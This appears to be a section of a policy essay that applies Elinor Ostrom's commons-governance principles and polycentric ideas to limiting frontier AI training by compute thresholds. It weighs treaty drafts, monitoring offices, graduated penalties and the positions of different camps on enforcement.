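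Castellón had a similar system, and some of its books of fines survive from the fifteenth century. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had around 25 chances a year to steal water, and the books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of the opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts for every one they caught, the farmers would still have obeyed the rules about 97% of the time. Most fines were a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones, so a farmer who stole water once in desperation had little reason to hate the guards.

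The Valencian rules still seem to work. *Encounters with the moral economy of water* (Trawick, Ortega-Reig and Palau-Salvador, 2014) reports on 113 interviews with farmers, officials and hired irrigators. Almost everyone agreed that all the farmers in an association received water equally often, and the tribunal often had no complaints to hear. But the farmers share control of the water with a public authority that now runs dams upstream, and they can't stop the city from building on their fields. The land irrigated by the tribunal's nine associations shrank from 6,329 hectares in 1965 to 3,792 in 2009.

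### Eight principles and the evidence for them

Ostrom looked for specific rules that successful communities shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She found eight more general principles instead:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
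4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.
6. People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, small organisations operate within larger ones.

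In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 later studies. For 77 cases, they recorded which principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. The totals below differ because many case descriptions did not cover every principle.

| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
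|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| People affected can change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors answer to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties rise in steps | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap way to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Small bodies within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Two forests in Nepal show why accountable monitors might matter. In one, local households paid the guards and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the households did not supervise them, and people were beginning to cut too much timber.

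These figures don't prove that the principles cause success. People who trust one another may find it easier both to appoint good monitors and to look after a forest. Cause and effect can also run the other way. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards for forests that were already in trouble.

The Adam Smith Institute's *Elinor Ostrom did not solve the Tragedy of the Commons* concludes only that social pressure and mutual agreement work in some times and places, which is a fair summary of the evidence. Cox and colleagues think several of the principles could plausibly apply to larger systems, but they studied only community management, so their results don't show whether the principles would work for a worldwide limit on AI.

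### From city government to climate policy

Ostrom's last principle fits an older idea called polycentric governance, rule by many overlapping authorities with no single one in charge. In the 1950s, many American reformers thought large cities had too many separate governments and wanted to merge them. Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband), Tiebout and Warren (1961) thought the reformers should first find out how well the existing arrangement worked. Independent authorities might function as a system by competing, signing contracts with one another and taking their disputes to a court.

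They also argued that the right size for an authority depends on the problem. A neighbourhood can run its own playground, but Pasadena could not clean up its air alone, because smog covered the whole Los Angeles region. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later compared police departments in American cities and never found a large one that gave residents better direct service than the smaller ones in the same metropolitan area.

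Allen (2013) distinguishes a polycentric system from a decentralized one in which a centre has delegated some of its authority and could presumably take it back. This distinction should matter to anyone who fears capture, because regional offices that an international AI body created and could abolish would offer little protection against the body itself.

Ostrom (2010) applied the idea to climate change, a global problem, in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*. She argued that cities, states and companies should cut emissions without waiting for a treaty. By then, more than 1,000 American mayors had promised cuts, and ten states had joined a scheme to auction permits for power-plant emissions. Many ways of cutting emissions also benefit the people who adopt them. For example, a family that insulates its house pays less for heating.

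She acknowledged that a factory can move somewhere with looser rules, and that some firms appeared to be producing a harmful gas mainly to earn credits for destroying it. She still considered a treaty necessary, and wrote that polycentric systems "are not a panacea". Cole (2022), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, observes that some scholars seem to have embraced the approach almost in desperation when global talks stalled. People who want to limit AI may be tempted to do the same.

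### What recent AI proposals would do

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats Ostrom's eight principles as ways to reduce destructive competition within a group while leaving room for experiments. Monitors would answer to users, and outside authorities would respect users' right to govern themselves. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets that right as legal recognition for trusts, cooperatives, foundations and licences through which people could govern AI together. This would suit the programmer who gives her models away, since she and her users could form a cooperative with its own rules.

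*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) divides oversight among four groups. Developers would handle training procedures, safety tests and documentation, and the organisations that deploy AI would monitor it locally and assess its effects. Regulators and legal institutions would set standards, decide liability and enforce the rules. Civil society and the public would contribute criticism, feedback and democratic pressure. The plan spreads oversight widely but leaves enforcement mostly with the state, so a decentralist would want to know how many independent regulators there would be.

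OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) takes a more centralised approach. It proposes a US national framework that builds on what state safety laws have in common, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. This would make a single federal body much more important. The rules might become more consistent as a result, but anyone who wanted to capture them would have an obvious target.

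### Ostrom's principles applied to a compute threshold

Ostrom's principles, applied to the law that requires outside checks above 10²⁶ FLOP, might produce an arrangement whose members are all organisations that control at least 10,000 advanced AI chips. The programmer with eight chips would have no duties under this arrangement.

An assembly would review the threshold every year. Large developers would hold half the votes, because they know the most about training and would have to follow the rule. Small developers and representatives of the public would hold the other half, since the threshold might one day reach the programmer and a dangerous model could harm anyone. A change would need a majority of each half, so the large developers couldn't raise the threshold alone or have it lowered without their consent.

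Three monitoring offices in different regions would each check every member, using the kinds of devices and inspections that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes. The members would pay for the offices jointly, and the assembly could dismiss a biased monitor. A company under investigation would have no vote on whether the monitor stays, just as a Valencian syndic takes no part in cases about his own canal.

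Making monitors answer to the people they monitor is riskier for AI than for irrigation. Farmers want strict guards because a thief takes their water. AI companies would also want the monitors to catch a cheating rival, but they might all prefer monitors who go easy on everyone, as the oil companies did with the agency that inspected their drilling. The public's half of the assembly would therefore need to approve any dismissal of a monitor.

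Disputes would go to a panel that charged nothing and ruled within ten days. The assembly could choose the panel by lot, as in Murcia, another Spanish irrigation district, where officials put the names of all the canals' representatives in bowls and draw a new court every month. A company would find it hard to win over the judges in advance if it didn't know who they would be.

Regional bodies would handle fines and orders, and could adopt stricter rules for their own territory. A council of these bodies would deal only with matters no region could manage alone, such as the supply of chips. Buterin's three-signature pause could sit above the council as a last resort.

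### One breach from warning to loss of chips

Suppose a company with 50,000 chips declares a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which should take 52 days. It secretly keeps going and passes the threshold on day 58. The table shows how penalties might rise, and how much compute the run would have used if the company ignored every step.

| Day | Response | Who decides | Compute used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
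| 60 | Private warning, with five days to explain why the chips are still busy | One monitoring office | 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 65 | Public notice, and daily inspections at the company's expense | Two monitoring offices | 1.12 × 10²⁶ |
| 75 | Finding of a breach, a fine and an order to stop | The disputes panel | 1.30 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 | Larger fines, and a ban on renting the company any more computing power | The regional body | 1.56 × 10²⁶ |
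| 120 | No more chips or spare parts from any supplier | The council of regional bodies | 2.07 × 10²⁶ |

Most breaches would probably end at the first or second step. The company might have miscounted, or its chips might be running customers' work. A warning is enough to settle such cases, and companies that expect fair treatment are more likely to report their own mistakes.

Small penalties also help when the rule is flawed. In a Japanese village that Ostrom describes, a guard caught thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles on common land before the official opening day. They thought the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. The village let them pay their fines by donating to the local school. If half the members of an AI arrangement broke the same rule, the assembly should probably review the rule before cutting off anyone's chip supply.

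The ladder works badly against a determined company. By day 120, the run would have used more than twice the compute allowed without checks. The final penalty wouldn't stop the run, because the company would still have its 50,000 chips. Somebody would have to cut off the electricity or enter the building, which normally requires help from the host country's government. If that government supported the company, the other regions could deny it future chips but could not easily stop the current run.

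### When one defector is enough

Ostrom's communities had known members who could see one another's behaviour, and they could usually repair the damage from a breach. A farmer whose neighbour stole his turn to irrigate might lose part of a crop, but he would get water again within a week or two. AI developers are fairly easy to list, at least while frontier training takes enormous clusters. Their behaviour is much harder to see, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. If a forbidden training run led to human extinction, the damage could not be repaired.

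Climate policy is also a poor guide for AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that a city avoids helps a little, even if other cities do nothing. With AI, safety depends on the least careful developer, because nineteen careful ones may not make up for one reckless one.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Suppose twenty developers each have one chance a year to start a forbidden run, and take it as rarely as Castellón's irrigators were recorded stealing water. The chance of at least one breach in five years is:

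1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

A compliance rate that kept the canals working for centuries would more likely than not allow at least one forbidden training run within five years. Most such runs might do no harm, but if one in twenty caused a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe over those five years would still be about 4%.

The temptation to break the rules is also different. A farmer who steals water gains one watering and still has to live among the same neighbours. Cox and colleagues cite two scholars who think Ostrom's successful communities depended on people being vulnerable to one another in this way. A developer who expected a forbidden model to give it a decisive lead might think that no later penalty could be enforced against it. Gradual sanctions work poorly on anyone who expects to escape enforcement before the penalties increase.

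Supporters of a polycentric limit can reply that few organisations run frontier clusters. With five developers instead of twenty, the same calculation gives an 18% chance of a breach in five years. Monitors could also watch five companies much more closely than Castellón's guards could watch 1,000 farmers. This reply is good for now, but it weakens as dangerous work takes fewer chips.

They can also point out that overlapping monitors are harder to capture. Suppose each of the three offices has an independent 20% chance of being captured by a company or government. If any office can publish a warning, a breach can be hidden only if all three are captured, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. With a single monitor, the risk would be 20%. As with the signers of Buterin's pause, the advantage shrinks if the offices aren't really independent.

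Neither reply solves the problem of slow sanctions, so the arrangement would need a faster procedure for the most serious breaches. For example, any two monitoring offices could order a run that had passed the threshold to stop for up to 14 days, and the panel could extend the order. If they acted on day 61, the run would stop at about 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Smaller breaches, such as a late report, would still start with a warning.

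This would give the monitors a power they could use against one company, which hardliners have reason to fear. On the assumptions above, the chance that somebody controls at least two of the three offices is about 10%, which is lower than the chance of controlling a single monitor but far from negligible. Compensation for wrongful suspensions would discourage misuse. If an hour on one chip costs $2, leaving 50,000 chips idle for 14 days costs about $34 million. A mistaken suspension would be expensive but repairable, because the company could save a copy of its model and resume later.

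## The least enforcement each side would accept

A power to suspend one company's training run asks more of decentralists than most of them have agreed to, but less than some safety researchers think necessary. Seven kinds of measure, in rough order of how much they compel people to do, make it easier to compare what each group would accept:

1. Voluntary disclosure: developers publish what they choose and pay no penalty for silence.
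2. Liability after harm: victims can sue the people responsible.
3. Private proof of compliance: anyone who trains above a threshold proves that they kept the rule, without showing their work.
4. Inspection of large sites: outsiders enter data centres, count chips and question staff.
5. A dormant power to pause: chips run normally unless the people who hold the keys stop them.
6. An active cap on training: nobody may train above a threshold.
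7. Control of small clusters and consumer devices.

On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House with only mild enforcement. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Even a hardline decentralist could accept that, but it wouldn't stop a reckless company.

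People who accept one measure don't necessarily accept all the milder ones. Buterin would accept a dormant pause but hasn't asked for inspectors to question a company's staff. Amodei wants evaluators inside every frontier company but opposes a pause.

### Where each camp stands

The evidence is mostly what prominent people have written, and many others in each camp may disagree with them. In the table, only the "Would probably accept" column is inferred.

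| Camp | Accepts (stated) | Would probably accept (inferred) | Opposes (stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliners | Voluntary safety research and public peer review | Perhaps liability, since it doesn't restrict development in advance | Chip tracking, kill switches and coercive enforcement in general |
| Open-weight advocates | Liability, and disclosure when AI controls sensitive equipment | Perhaps proofs that only giant developers must supply | Licences and safety standards for developing models |
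| d/acc supporters | Liability first, then a dormant pause for industrial chips | Private proofs above a high threshold | Control of consumer devices, and exemptions for militaries |
| Compute-governance researchers | Compute thresholds, and inspection of sites with thousands of chips | A dormant pause with independent signers | Policing citizens' computers |
| Frontier laboratories | Evaluators inside companies, and limits on speed or capability | Private proofs, which expose less than evaluators would see | A stop or pause, in Anthropic's case |
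| Treaty advocates | A cap on training, and monitoring of fairly small clusters | A higher threshold as a first stage | Monitoring consumer computers |

The hardline row relies on *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia*, and the open-weight row mostly on Howard, so both could easily misrepresent the wider camp. Buterin speaks for d/acc. According to EconoTimes, his alternative to trusting one laboratory includes cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight, so he would probably accept private proofs. Compute-governance researchers often want thresholds for a modest purpose; *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, describes them as an initial filter for finding models that may be dangerous.

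Some open-weight advocates want a different kind of strong law. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asked Amodei to support a rule that any model a company offers to the public must have open weights. Companies could keep internal and research models private, though governments could still get access to them. Gold expects the rule to slow development, presumably because a company would earn less from a model that its rivals could also run. But a company could keep its best model private and use it to build the next one, which is what worries Amodei most.

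Amodei has asked for more enforcement than Buterin has. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei would let the government block a model's release, and its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A defined procedure would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei also wrote that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, because one company's defection could put the public at risk. But he would combine the law with strict export controls against China and a block on its remote use of data centres, which would not give the equal footing Buterin wants.

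OpenAI's executives also want limits, but it is unclear how anyone would set the pace of AI progress. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a plan by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak for keeping humans in control. The plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, but Mowshowitz writes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one. Mowshowitz himself thinks not building superintelligent AI is the only plan less doomed than handing control to AI.

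None of these texts proposes control of home computers, and most of the camps explicitly oppose it. This is probably the widest agreement in the dispute. But a strict limit may eventually need such control to keep working.

### The draft treaty

Treaty proposals generally set lower compute thresholds than national laws do. An early draft by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and had governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

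In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe and a halt might have to last decades. The draft's thresholds would affect many decentralized and open projects.

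| Size of training run | Rule | Projects of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | A run of about a week on 16 H100s |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring | Pluralis-8B, INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exceptions | DeepSeek-R1 and the planned Marin model |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. It is there because governments may be able to stop people from substantially improving open weights, even though nobody can recall them.

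For a run that needed approval, the developer would have to give the treaty's technical body all the training code and supervised access to all the data. One inspector from each government would attend in person, and either could refuse. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. These terms are close to the opposite of a private proof. The programmer with eight chips would also need approval to train one model for more than about 36 days at 40% utilisation.

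The United States and China would initially form the executive council, and each would have a veto. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This limit on emergency power is sensible, but the arrangement still fails Buterin's test of credible neutrality because it names two countries and gives them authority over everyone else.

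Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls. If these failed, governments could disrupt the project by other means, presumably including sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips in declared sites would make them easier to disable. Under the draft, anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation would also be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so a careless volunteer would start in a much worse position than a farmer who took too much water in Valencia.

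Scher and colleagues concede that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They think the danger is greater without a treaty, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a serious answer to hardliners, but it will persuade only those who think superintelligence is fairly near and somebody could control it.

### Sixteen chips and the consumer exemption

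Anyone whose chips together had more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The programmer's eight, worth roughly $250,000, could stay where they are, although the draft allows for lowering the limit to eight. Owners of larger clusters could usually still own their chips but might have to move them into a bigger data centre and use them remotely.

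A home computer is far below this limit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, as much as 40 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. But the draft also treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, and its definition of an AI chip may include repurposed consumer hardware. Forty-one volunteers each contributing one such card might therefore form a covered cluster, and the 330 machines that trained Pluralis-8B very likely would form one.

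Buterin's exemption for consumer devices would thus survive at first for people who work alone, but perhaps not for people who pool their computers. Better training methods would then put pressure on the rest of it. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To keep covering the same capability, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to:

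16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 after one year

16 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.8 after two years

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6 after three years

If the true rate were tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the limit would fall below a single H100 in about 14 months. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think doing so would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. They propose restricting the research that makes training more efficient.

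The restrictions would cover work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

Restricting research moves control from computers to knowledge. The programmer could keep her eight chips but might break the law by publishing a better way to train a model, even if she never ran it. Many decentralists would find that at least as offensive as a chip registry, since cypherpunks argued throughout the 1990s that code was speech. However, if research stays free and methods keep improving, a lasting limit has to cover smaller and smaller machines. A decentralist can protect both home computers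 and open research only by accepting that the limit will be temporary.

### What supporters need and what they could give up

For someone who fears human extinction, a limit has to cover every developer capable of the dangerous work, including militaries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The checks must also detect a forbidden training run before it finishes, and somebody must be able to stop it.

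Secrecy is the easiest thing for supporters to give up. They could publish the rules, the device designs and the reasons for every decision, and keep only developers' work and the locations of upcoming inspections private.

Supporters could give up some discretion by lowering the threshold according to a formula, but they can't safely give up all of it, because progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. A formula based on the average would miss a jump like that. The draft's 30-day emergency change is a reasonable compromise, but a decentralist would want independent bodies to decide whether to extend it.

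National control is harder to give up, since no treaty could work without the United States and China. Those governments might keep a veto over new restrictions but let others check compliance and approve suspensions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly could also be one of the bodies that must approve a suspension, although this goes beyond Landemore's proposal that it set the pace of frontier AI.

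Permanence is the most painful concession for treaty advocates. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they aren't confident that it would be long enough. Suppose an agreement expires every two years unless its members renew it, and each renewal has an 80% chance of passing. Lasting ten years takes four renewals:

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

For the limit to have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, each renewal vote would need a 97.4% chance of passing. Automatic expiry is therefore a large concession, even if most members want the limit to continue. Irving makes a smaller concession in his plan for a single company to pause, since training would resume if others didn't join.

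### A candidate package

The ranges overlap most around private proofs and inspection of very large sites. They don't overlap at all between hardliners, who reject coercive enforcement, and treaty advocates, who think anything less would fail. Even supporters of a limit disagree about whether it should stop frontier training or only slow it. A package meant for the middle might have these terms:

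- An industrial-only threshold: any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP needs outside safety checks. Consumer devices and owners of fewer than 1,000 industrial AI chips are exempt.
- Private proofs: chips attest to the size of each run, and auditors repeat random parts of it in a guarded facility.
- Independent signers: three of five bodies, based in different countries, must sign before anyone can suspend a run that breaks the rule.
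- Automatic expiry: the agreement ends after two years unless two-thirds of the participating countries renew it.
- No state exemption: military data centres supply the same proofs as private ones.
- Public audit: anyone can read the rules, examine the device designs and see every suspension order.

The programmer would have no duties, and her chips would take about a century to reach the threshold anyway. An owner with just under 1,000 chips would reach it in about 290 days, which leaves a gap, though not a very large one at first. Training Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the threshold, so today's volunteer networks could continue without approval.

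Five signers offer fairly good protection against misuse. If each has an independent 20% chance of capture, the chance that somebody would control at least three of them is about 6%. But the host government would still have to carry out a suspension.

The ban on state exemptions would be hard to enforce. A government could declare its military data centres and use private proofs to protect the data inside them, but it could also hide some of them. Even a military that declared them all would have to trust attestation hardware that might contain another country's backdoor.

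The limit would also weaken as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, developers could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ by the first renewal, still more than twice what Covenant-72B used. If it rose tenfold each year, they would need only 10²³, well within reach of volunteers. The members would then have to extend the limit to volunteer networks, restrict research or accept that the limit no longer stopped the same work. Because the limit would expire automatically, they would at least have to make that choice openly.

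No camp has endorsed this package, so the reactions described here are inferences. D/acc supporters and compute-governance researchers would probably accept most of it. Treaty advocates might accept it as a first stage, since Scher and colleagues describe reaching their full agreement gradually, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Frontier laboratories might accept it if their Chinese rivals did. Open-weight advocates would probably be divided, and hardliners would refuse.

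### The objections that would remain

Hardliners would object that the means of enforcement would outlast the rule, and no part of the package answers this objection. When the rule expired after two years, governments would still have the list of large clusters, the attestation software and an institution experienced in stopping training runs. The members could agree to delete the records, but nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

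An open-weight advocate has the more specific complaint that the checks might favour closed companies even if the rule treated everyone alike. Outside evaluators would have good reason to be stricter about a model whose weights anyone could download, because its developer couldn't withdraw it later. Having evaluators assess only the safety of training would reduce this bias, but they would then have to ignore one of the main ways a finished model could do harm.

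D/acc supporters might dislike the suspension power because it applies to one developer at a time, unlike Buterin's pause. But stopping the world's data centres because one company broke a rule would be far too disruptive, so a limit meant for everyday use probably needs some enforcement against individual developers. Whether d/acc supporters would accept that is the most important question their published statements leave open.

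Compute-governance researchers see the package's main weakness as its unfinished devices. If the agreement began now, it would rely heavily on inspectors, and the proofs would be less private than promised.

Laboratories would object most strongly to equal treatment if China stayed out, because their governments would be asking them to wait for checks while competitors carried on. Amodei proposes to address that danger by restricting China's access to chips. A decentralist could allow the agreement to begin only once both countries had joined. That would meet the laboratories' objection, but either government could then prevent any limit by refusing to join.

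Treaty advocates would say that the package lets dangerous training continue. Its threshold is ten times as high as the one above which they would forbid training, and training above it requires only a safety check. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a safe limit has to be well below the point of danger. They admit that their own numbers are guesses. But if they are right about how little warning there would be, passing a check is weak evidence that the next training run is safe, and even a perfectly neutral and private version of the package would not be enough.
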